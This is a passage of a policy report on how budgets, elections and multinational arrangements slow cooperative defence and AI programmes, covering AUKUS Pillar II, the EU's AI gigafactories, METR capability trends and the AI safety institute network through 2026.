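The clearest harm was lost knowledge. Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's special representative on AUKUS, told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that all three countries had changed administrations and lost key officials, and that leadership and understanding of the programme had suffered. Britain had replaced its entire Pillar II team. When a programme has no fixed goal, much of what its officials know is not written down, so their departure does more harm than in a project with detailed plans.

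New governments also ordered reviews. Lovegrove conducted Britain's between September and December 2024, soon after Labour took power. The Trump administration announced its own in June 2025 and finished it in December. Australia also held one. In October 2025, while the US review was still open, Donald Trump declared "full steam ahead" on AUKUS, Shephard Media's *AUKUS update* reported. When Lovegrove gave evidence in November, Britain and Australia had already agreed on four areas for joint projects and were waiting for the United States. Companies also had to wait, and Lovegrove acknowledged their frustration.

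The three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project" on 30 May 2026, more than 56 months after the pact began. The British and American reviews together took about ten of those months, or roughly 18%. That share overstates the harm they did, because Lovegrove's review found that Pillar II was pursuing too many ideas and recommended fewer, which is how the number came down to four. Without that review, the programme might have pursued more ideas and moved no faster.

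Pillar I is a better comparison for Pillar II than any outside programme because it had the same three governments, elections and reviews. The United States Studies Centre judged in 2025 that Pillar I was more or less on track. It had a definite product, a plan that ran to 2053 and an Australian agency with more than 550 staff. Pillar II began with four priority areas, expanded to eight within a year, and had almost no money of its own. The partners took three years to decide to fund it from existing national programmes.

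The gap in spending is still large. At the May meeting, Healey promised more than £150 million for the signature project and put new British investment in submarine production at £6 billion in the current Parliament, about 40 times as much (Australian Department of Defence, *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore*, 2026).

Pillar I has problems too. In April 2026, British members of parliament found that investment in the shipyard at Barrow had slipped, and they warned that political leadership had weakened. They attributed the pact's troubles to "a lack of funding or prioritisation" and saw no underlying technical fault, according to V2 Radio's *UK's landmark defence pact with US and Australia is under threat* (2026). Elections and reviews can account for some of the delay in both pillars, but they can't explain why Pillar II did so much worse, since both pillars faced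 the same calendars.

#### Results by late 2026

Healey said in May that the AUKUS partners had for too long "talked too much and delivered too little". Their signature project is an attempt to change that by producing sensors, weapons and other payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles, with deliveries from 2027.

According to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026), each partner will first develop its own payloads to fit the others' vehicles, and the partners will design and build some together only after that. This order suits countries with different calendars, because if one country's budget is late in the first phase, the other two can still finish their equipment. The drawback is that "joint development" begins as three national projects whose payloads are compatible with each other's vehicles.

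After a week of tests off San Diego in October, Britain took responsibility for three payloads, including an advanced sonar and a submarine-detection sensor. Shephard Media's *Five years on* noted that month that the partners had still not said what would follow the first project. In December, *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, warned that successful experiments do not by themselves put equipment into military hands. It recommends measuring the time from an agreed military need to first use. By that standard, Pillar II will not have its first serious result until next year, and only if the payloads arrive.

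### NATO bought a finished system

NATO, with 32 members, got an AI system into service much faster than any of these three-country programmes. In April 2025 it announced that it had bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The software uses AI to combine intelligence from many sources and helps commanders plan operations and choose targets. NATO said the purchase was one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from its first statement of what it needed, and that its operational command would start using the system within 30 days.

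This was quick because the allies had little to agree on. One agency bought one product for one command. The allies did not have to divide the work among their countries' companies or settle who would own the design, which Palantir already owned.

The six months don't include most of the development work, though. The American defence department started the original Maven project in 2017, the same year that Merkel and Macron launched FCAS, and spent years developing it on its own budget. NATO avoided the delays of joint development by letting one country develop the system first, but it also accepted dependence on an American supplier. In June 2026, the brief American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model showed that a buyer can lose a system more suddenly than a co-owner can.

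Buying is the obvious choice for governments that want AI in use soon and can accept that risk, but it does not help those that are cooperating so they can stop depending on someone else's model.

### Do more partners mean more delay?

Officials often assume that each country that joins a project makes it slower and more expensive. Defence economists have long used the rule of thumb that, with *n* partners, total development cost rises with the square root of *n* and development time rises with the cube root. The table shows the rule's predictions if partners split the cost equally, with the cost and time for one country working alone each set to 1.

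| Partners | Total development cost | Cost to each partner | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.59 |

On these numbers, cooperation wastes money overall but saves each partner money, which is why governments keep doing it. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, came to a similar view in *Maximising the Benefits of Defence Equipment Co-operation* (2001), which counted 64 cooperative programmes involving Britain. According to FlightGlobal, developing them could cost twice as much as developing a national programme, but a country that paid less than half of the total would still save money.

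The Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation* cites a 1999 review by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that schedule slippage and cost overruns were both 30% higher in transnational arms projects than in comparable national ones. This doesn't show that projects with four partners are slower than those with two.

In *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, Hartley and Braddon (2014) ran a regression on a limited sample of European defence and aerospace projects and compared Airbus, a multinational company, with Boeing. They found no evidence that more partner nations lengthened development. Oddly, slides from CSIS, an American think tank, cite Hartley as the source of evidence that more partners bring more inefficiency.

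The result deserves some caution. Hartley and Braddon complain about the data, and a real effect can easily go unnoticed in a small sample. They measured efficiency by development time, so partners might still add to the cost. A project that collapses, such as the FCAS fighter, also never gets a completed development time. If large groups collapse more often, a study of finished aircraft will make them look better than they are.

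Still, GCAP, FCAS and Pillar II fit Hartley and Braddon better than they fit the rule of thumb. All have had three main partners, but their outcomes have differed widely. The FCAS dispute was essentially between two companies, Dassault and Airbus. GCAP's partners gave design authority to one company that their firms own equally, which removed much of what Dassault and Airbus fought over. Pillar II's partners had no comparable dispute, though for years they also lacked a comparable project.

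Burnham's invitation to Germany may soon provide another case. By the rule of thumb, a fourth equal partner would raise GCAP's total development cost by 15%, cut each country's bill by 13% and add 10% to the time. If all the work between July 2026 and 2035 took that much longer, the fighter would arrive about ten months late. The rule is too unreliable for planning, but Pistorius gave a more concrete reason to expect delay. The present partners spent years on their contracts, and German entry would need their consent and could mean a long revision. Germany expects to choose its course in the first quarter of 2027. Talks on entry would then fall in the same year as the Italian campaign and the search for GCAP's next contract. The German budget committee, which examines large military contracts one by one, would also have to give its approval before Edgewing is paid.

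## Public budgets and the speed of AI development

GCAP waited about nine months for Britain's investment plan, but its partners still intend to fly the same aircraft in 2035. An AI project that waits nine months may have to change what it is building. The extent of the change depends on how fast the technology moves and which parts of the plan go out of date. A power connection, for example, stays useful much longer than a target for a model's capabilities.

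### What METR measures

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It defines length as the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. METR times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI.) One way to write the curve is:

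P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/H)^k]

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person just under seven hours. Such a model can't be relied on to finish three days of work.

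Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. They found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of every seven months since 2019. The table applies both rates to public decisions of different lengths.

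| Public decision | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in horizon | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal change for the EU's AI gigafactories | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| A delay like GCAP's | 9 months | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Gigafactories, from announcement to opening | 42 months | 11.7 | 3,300 times | 64 times |
| One EU budget period | 84 months | 23.3 | 10.6 million times | 4,096 times |

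The bottom row is a calculation rather than a forecast. Multiplying 27 hours by 10.6 million gives a task that would take one person about 140,000 working years. METR could never time anyone on such a task, so the measure would have become meaningless long before then.

The current figures are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, discussed a model whose estimated horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the latest rate. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked some models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

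Results from real work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasters who extend METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research, and that the overestimate is growing.

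Whether OpenAI's numbers support Naam depends on how reliable a model has to be. Fitting the curve above to those numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough fit to two data points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of tasks measured. Still, it suggests that Naam is right about work that has to succeed most of the time and less right about work where someone can discard the failures.

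The rate of progress can change too. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because AI helped with the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this very well.

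The nine-month row is the most useful one for a government. If a project specifies today what its model must be able to do, that specification will probably look modest by the time a delayed budget arrives, whichever rate turns out to be right. Nobody knows enough to write such a specification for seven years ahead.

### What a fixed budget buys

Abecassis and colleagues started from an estimate that the leading training run of 2025 cost $480 million in hardware and electricity, excluding staff. They assumed this cost would grow 2.4 times a year, reaching $6.6 billion in 2028. At that rate, a fixed annual budget that covered one leading run in 2025 would cover about 7% of one in 2028.

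The growth rate came from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which found that training costs had risen two- to threefold a year for eight years. Newer estimates fall on both sides of that rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives 3.5 times a year. Using Epoch AI's database of models, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive known training run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, or doubled each year.

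| Growth in cost per year | Leading run in 2028, starting from $480 million in 2025 | Share of it that the 2025 sum would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times (Poleg) | $3.8 billion | 12.5% |
| 2.4 times (Abecassis and colleagues) | $6.6 billion | 7% |
| 3.5 times (Epoch AI) | $20.6 billion | 2% |

The lowest rate is probably too low. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, so the costs of newer flagship models may be missing. If so, the 7% figure is more likely to make the fixed budget look too large than too small.

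The blueprint's figures for hardware already look out of date. It projected that the leading compute cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. By mid-2026 the largest known data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, had cost $35 billion. That sum includes buildings and power equipment, which the blueprint left out. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes about 60% of the lifetime cost of a large data centre to servers. That share of $35 billion is $21 billion, so the industry seems to have reached the 2028 figure two years early.

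A frontier laboratory also pays for much more than one training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including capacity to serve customers, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The EU and its member states hope to put a total of €10 billion of public money into seven gigafactories over several years, slightly more than Anthropic spent in that quarter.

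A fixed budget buys more compute each year. Epoch AI finds that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar every year, so the same sum buys 3.3 times as much compute after three years. But if compute for leading training runs keeps growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year, it will grow 125-fold over the same period.

Better chips also make delay less wasteful, because a government that buys nine months late gets about 35% more compute for its money. But leading training runs grow 3.3-fold in that time, so the government's compute falls by 60% relative to theirs. The wait therefore helps a hospital network that wants to run medical models but badly hurts a laboratory trying to match the best models.

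These growth rates may not last. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. Lengthening runs has supplied about a third of past growth. The industry already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI points out that producing compute much faster would require dramatic economic changes. A slowdown would help public projects more than any reform of their budgets, but they can hardly plan on one.

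### The gigafactories, from announcement to working machines

The EU's gigafactories show where the time goes in a public programme.

| Step | Date | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Commission announces the plan | February 2025 | 0 |
| Commission proposes the legal change | 15 July 2025 | 5 |
| Planned start of the amended law | 20 January 2026 | 11 |
| Call for bids opens | 30 July 2026 | 17 |
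| Last deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 24 |
| Expected award decisions | Early 2027 | 24 or slightly more |
| Expected start of construction | Later in 2027 | About 30 |
| First sites expected to operate | Second half of 2028 | About 42 |

The Commission had suggested that it might choose the sites by the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). It expected four or five interested groups but received 77 proposals for 60 locations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, now hopes projects can start by about November 2027.

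The EU will have spent longer deciding who builds the gigafactories than building them is supposed to take. They are supposed to open within 18 months of signing. Epoch AI estimates that private companies need about two years to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt.

The legal change took six months even though hardly anyone opposed it. The European Parliament backed its report on the proposal by 604 votes to 37. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), officials saved time by replacing a vote at a meeting with a written procedure and dropping the usual twenty-day wait after publication. This would bring the law into force on 20 January instead of 9 February, to give states more time to find national money.

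Speeding up the law saved twenty days, which made little difference because the programme was waiting for money and signatures. EuroHPC JU had planned to open the call in February 2026 or later, just after states signed their joint purchasing agreement, but opened it at the end of July, five months after the earliest planned date.

One funding rule may explain why the deadline for the smaller projects then moved to February 2027. EuroHPC JU's guidance before the call let a state without an adopted budget give a provisional commitment if it made the commitment firm six weeks before bids closed. If the organisers applied the same rule to 2027 money, states had to make firm commitments by 1 October under the original deadline of 12 November, before most parliaments had voted, and have until 24 December under the new one. Germany normally passes its budget in November and France in December,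 so the organisers could have foreseen the problem.

The delay has also affected plans that depended on the machines. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, and on the French supercomputer Alice Recoque in 2026. The gigafactories won't be open by then, and EuroHPC JU now expects Alice Recoque in 2027 (*EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026).

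#### A target measured against European machines

Agence Europe reports that a smaller gigafactory must start with at least 25,000 advanced processors, as many as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, and later reach 75,000. The larger ones must eventually have at least 100,000. These thresholds are multiples of what Europe already owns, so they have not changed as the leading sites have grown. Between mid-2026 and November, the capacity of the largest known data centre rose from about 700,000 to 1.5 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022.

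Newer chips are more powerful, so the two chip counts aren't directly comparable. If each gigafactory processor has the computing power of four H100s, a large site would have just over a quarter of the capacity of today's largest data centre, and about a ninth of what Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site by January 2028, before any gigafactory is likely to open. That is still a great deal of compute for European companies and universities, but a poor basis for competing to train the largest model.

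### "CERN for AI", RAISE and the next EU budget

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised in July 2024 to pool Europe's AI research resources in a way similar to CERN. Sixteen months later the Commission launched a pilot called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE is a virtual institute with no central laboratory, meant to coordinate compute, data, funding and researchers for AI in science. The pilot received €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, roughly a quarter of the cost of the leading training run of 2025.

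The Commission could set up RAISE within an existing programme, without a new budget, so the pilot started fairly quickly but is small. EFAI, the laboratory that seven states launched in December 2026, comes closer to von der Leyen's original promise, but it arrived more than two years after she made that promise and relies heavily on private money. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so any large successor to the RAISE pilot will need money from the EU's 2028–34 budget.

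Most of the planned EU funding for AI gigafactories has not yet been secured. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the maximum EU contribution for a smaller site as €100 million in the first phase and €400 million in the second. Larger sites could receive twice as much. The first-phase contributions add up to the €1 billion already secured. Member states should match that amount, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The total would then be about €2 billion, which is what Anthropic spends on compute in three weeks.

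The European Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028–34 in July 2025, and the 27 EU governments had still not agreed on it by early December 2026. The previous negotiation lasted from May 2018 to December 2020 and finished two weeks before the new budget period began. Brexit, the pandemic and a dispute with Hungary and Poland over the rule of law complicated that negotiation, so the current one may go faster. But the French and Italian elections of 2027 could slow it.

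If the governments miss the deadline, the EU treaties extend the spending limits from the final year of the current budget until they agree. That keeps the EU running, but it doesn't renew programmes whose own laws expire in 2027. The second phase of the gigafactories could then fit under the spending limit but have no programme to fund it, much as a stopgap budget in Washington leaves out new projects.

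Even if the EU agreed its next long-term budget on time, it would be setting limits in 2027 for spending in 2034. Those limits can change, because the EU votes a budget every year and can revise the long-term plan midway. It last revised the plan in February 2024, eight months after the Commission asked. That was quick for an agreement among 27 governments, but eight months is long enough for METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete to double twice.

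No plausible public budget could keep up with the cost of frontier training for the whole period. At the blueprint's growth rate, one leading training run each year from 2028 to 2034 would cost a total of about $2.2 trillion, close to the EU's entire proposed budget. Private companies couldn't sustain that spending for long either, which is another reason to doubt that the trend will last until 2034.

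### Renting, staging, reserves and smaller goals

Governments can't pass a budget every 3.6 months, but they can choose purchases that suffer less from waiting.

Governments could rent compute, as even leading developers do. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use one data centre built by its competitor xAI and part of another, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a digest of AI news. Renting lets a project start before it has built its own data centre, and a parliament can approve the spending year by year. But the parliament could also stop paying in any year, and the owner could raise the price.

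Abecassis and colleagues accept renting computing power only as a way to begin. They warn that a foreign provider could fail to protect data, tamper with a model's behaviour or cut off access in a political dispute. Renting from a European company avoids some of these risks, though most of the chips would still come from American suppliers.

Under the gigafactory scheme, a consortium can ask for public money up front or, in a form of renting, for payments spread over about five years. The public partners get a share of the computing time for five years either way. EuroHPC JU sets the spread-out payments so that they also cover the project's cost of capital. If that cost is 8%, a government that can't find all the cash in one budget year would pay about 25% more in total by making five equal payments, one at the end of each year.

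A government that buys chips in stages gets better ones with the later money. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, spending half the budget now and half in two years yields about 61% more compute than spending everything today, but the government has half as much compute until then. Suppliers also can't be sure the later money will come. A gigafactory bidder must decide now whether to pay for enough land and grid capacity for a full-size site, even though the site may never grow that large. Some bidders will presumably ask for more money to take that risk, and others won't bid.

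A budget reserve can cover the cost of a delay. If training costs rise 2.4-fold a year, a project that slips by nine months needs 93% more money to buy the same share of a leading run. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.5-fold a year, it needs 156% more. Few finance ministries would leave that much money unspent, and a visible reserve is tempting to cut when money runs short elsewhere. EuroHPC JU has suggested a cheaper option, a list of good gigafactory proposals that narrowly miss selection and could receive funding later. The list would save the time of running another competition, but it sets aside no money, and a proposal's prices and chips will be outdated after two years on it.

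The last option is to choose goals that depend less on scale. Abecassis and colleagues suggest many small exploratory projects alongside a few large ones, emphasizing new algorithms and trustworthy models. They cite China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which spent less and still built models fairly close to the best. METR's results also offer some support. Models remain weak at designing evaluations, so people who do it well are likely to stay useful longer than a particular set of chips.

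A government that chooses this option gives up independence. Abecassis and colleagues themselves say that only models competitive with the frontier would free their members from relying on foreign ones. A public laboratory that works on better evaluations or algorithms could do excellent research and still leave its government as dependent on American companies as before. This option doesn't solve the problem for a state whose main worry is another sudden cut-off like that of Mythos in June 2026.

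Small-scale research is also getting expensive. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. A laboratory with 100 researchers working this way for 220 days a year would need about $53 million for agents alone, nearly half of RAISE's pilot funding. It could economise and might negotiate a discount. But it would probably buy the agents from the companies it was set up to depend on less, unless it settled for open models, which anyone can download and run.

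## Shared safety standards when national policies change at different times

Shared safety standards depend on several countries keeping their rules consistent for years while the technology and the ministers change. A late budget rarely threatens these standards. Since 2024, a network of AI safety institutes has been the main attempt to do the technical part of this work. Elections have disrupted the network, and so have policy changes between elections.

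### From a common test to an enforced rule

Suppose ten governments agree that developers must test new models for hacking ability and hold back any model that completes more than half of a set of tasks. Their institutes must also agree on how to run the test, including how many attempts a model gets at each task. If a model has a 20% chance of completing each task per attempt, it will complete about 20% of the tasks with one attempt at each and about 89% with ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so two competent institutes could reach opposite conclusions about whether it should be held back.

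The network encountered this problem in its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reports that minor differences in method could affect the results. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that experts had also not agreed on what separates a "frontier" model from an "advanced" one, or on what counts as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

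Once the institutes have a test method, they can take it to an international standards body such as the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. Even then, the test is voluntary until a legislature or regulator in each country makes it compulsory. Some authority must also be able to see the results and punish a developer that ignores them. If one country doesn't do this, the other nine can keep its companies' models out of their markets, but they can't stop those companies from training the models or using them internally.

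Work on a safety standard starts again after each version, because developers may soon have models for which the test is too easy. A government can comply fully with the first version and, after an election, decline to adopt the second. National rules would then diverge even though no government had left the agreement.

### The institutes since 2023

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes around the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to connect these institutes. That November, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The nine were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

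The members agreed to work on safety research, testing methods, common ways to interpret the results, and wider participation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, whose institute became the first chair. But they had given their institutes different jobs. The Centre for Future Generations noted that the Seoul agreement left each government to decide what "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI meant in practice. France had no institute until January 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

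The United States took the chair about two weeks after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election. On his first day in office, Trump revoked the executive order that had guided Joe Biden's AI safety policy. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to oppose foreign rules it considered too burdensome for American companies.

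Britain had already turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In December, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the change as part of a wider trend.

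The technical work continued under the new names. In two more joint exercises in 2025, members tested models in ten languages and then tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members completed their first guide to best practice in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guide explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to show its full ability. It came 20 months after the network's launch, and no developer has to follow it. The members now plan to agree on further practices, especially for testing agents.

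All ten founding members, including the United States, still belonged to the network that July, and their guide builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency. Specialists could evidently keep cooperating on measurement after their political leaders had stopped agreeing on regulation, though the task had become narrower. Agreeing on how to measure a model's hacking ability is easier than agreeing on what level should stop its release.

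### Elections or changes of mind?

The American change is the clearest example of an election's effect. One administration helped found the network and chaired it. The next, from the other party, renamed the US institute and changed its mission within five months of taking office.

Britain's policy changed without a change of government. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 took part in the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November, then renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It may have wanted to stay close to the new administration in Washington, in which case the American election led to the change in British policy.

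The two governments also refused to sign the declaration of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, but for different reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer complained that the text lacked practical clarity and did too little on national security, TVC News reported. A count of signatures alone would not show that Britain wanted a more specific text and the United States wanted fewer rules.

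In November 2026, under Andy Burnham, Britain did sign a declaration in a French-led initiative. The new text covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which is much closer to what Starmer's spokesperson had asked for, so Britain might well have signed it under Starmer too. The change of prime minister may still have helped.

Partners can plan around an election, but they can't know in advance when a government will change its mind. Remedies such as a shared election day or a better meeting schedule would not have stopped the British institute from dropping "safety" from its name.

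### When the legal deadlines move

The EU postponed part of its AI Act without a change of leadership. Companies were due to meet new duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, from 2 August 2026. Similar duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, were due a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both sets of duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amended law moves the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

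Ursula von der Leyen led both the Commission that proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the one that proposed the delay. The delay was partly practical, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance. The Commission had also become more worried about the cost of regulation to European industry. It is hard to say whether either reason alone would have been enough.

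The EU's delay widened its gap with South Korea, another member of the institute network, whose AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. Under the original EU dates, South Korea's duties for "high-impact" AI would have started about six months before the EU's high-risk duties. The gap is now more than 22 months. South Korea promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the practical gap is smaller. Still, a company that sells hiring software in both markets must follow South Korea's rules now while preparing for EU rules whose dates have already moved once.

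The Omnibus affected frontier safety less than these dates might suggest, because the duties it postponed depend mainly on what a company uses AI for. A separate part of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

### Eighteen days in June

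The EU needed eight months to change its dates, while the US government banned foreign access to Anthropic's models with just a letter from the Commerce Department, dated 12 June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. This applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

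Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public only three days before the US order limiting foreign access, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The company responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

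The dispute was about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

The leaders of the G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, began their summit in France three days after the order. Emmanuel Macron urged them to regulate advanced AI together, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to draw up limits, WGAU (2026) reported. But the G7 is an informal group and can't overrule an American licence requirement. The Commerce Department authorised release to specific "trusted partners". The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

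In this case, a single government changed its mind in 18 days. In another intervention that summer, US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026).

If the allied institutes had already agreed on a standard for testing a bypass and on how serious one must be to justify a suspension, other governments could have checked the American decision and might even have supported it. No standard would have stopped Washington from acting alone, though, and a government that believes it has found a serious security risk will not want to wait for a committee to decide.

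### Who signed what in 2026

Governments signed four main sets of promises on AI between June and November 2026. None includes both the United States and China.

| Initiative | Signatories | What they agreed to | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), July | 29 states at first, 38 by November; led by China | Build AI capacity, align governance rules and technical standards | A treaty, for states that ratify it |
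| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Seek mandatory testing, common standards and possibly a new international institution | Nothing in law |
| Paris call, November | Nine governments by the next day, plus AI companies | Make evaluations comparable, publish findings, share warnings of serious incidents | Nothing in law |
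| Pax Silica, June and November | 35 countries in June; the United States and nine partners in November | Promote AI and protect its supply chains | Political declarations; working groups |

WAICO has the firmest legal basis. Its members will pay annual contributions and must give at least a year's notice to leave, according to Magliveras (2026). Two-thirds of the members must attend a meeting, and decisions need consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, at least 20 must attend, and if only 20 do and nobody abstains, a decision needs 14 votes. Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two-thirds.

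The WAICO treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. This gets the organisation started without waiting for slow parliaments, but two countries could then make its first decisions. China was the first to ratify (La Verità, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, 2026), and Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November (Klerk.ru). By then, members had held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). So far, WAICO binds its members to an organisation but not to any particular safety test.

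The leaders who signed the September call asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capabilities, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But the leaders did not specify which capabilities would bring states together, Hindustan Times pointed out. They left that decision, the hardest one, to later talks, when some of them may no longer be in office.

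The Paris call is more specific. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format and to create a public repository for them. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut models down, even during training. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to set up a permanent one. This may explain why France and Britain, which were not among the original signatories in September, could accept the call.

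The text of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security changed after it was announced. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments on 9 November. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and included "verification" among the urgent priorities. Only five of the 20 countries from the September call had signed by then. BetaKit reported that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

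Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, accepts the Paris signatories' aims but expects them to fail without regulators to follow up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The history of the institutes supports that doubt. A new government that dislikes the Paris call can stop publishing its results without withdrawing. The planned repository would at least let other countries see that the results had stopped arriving.

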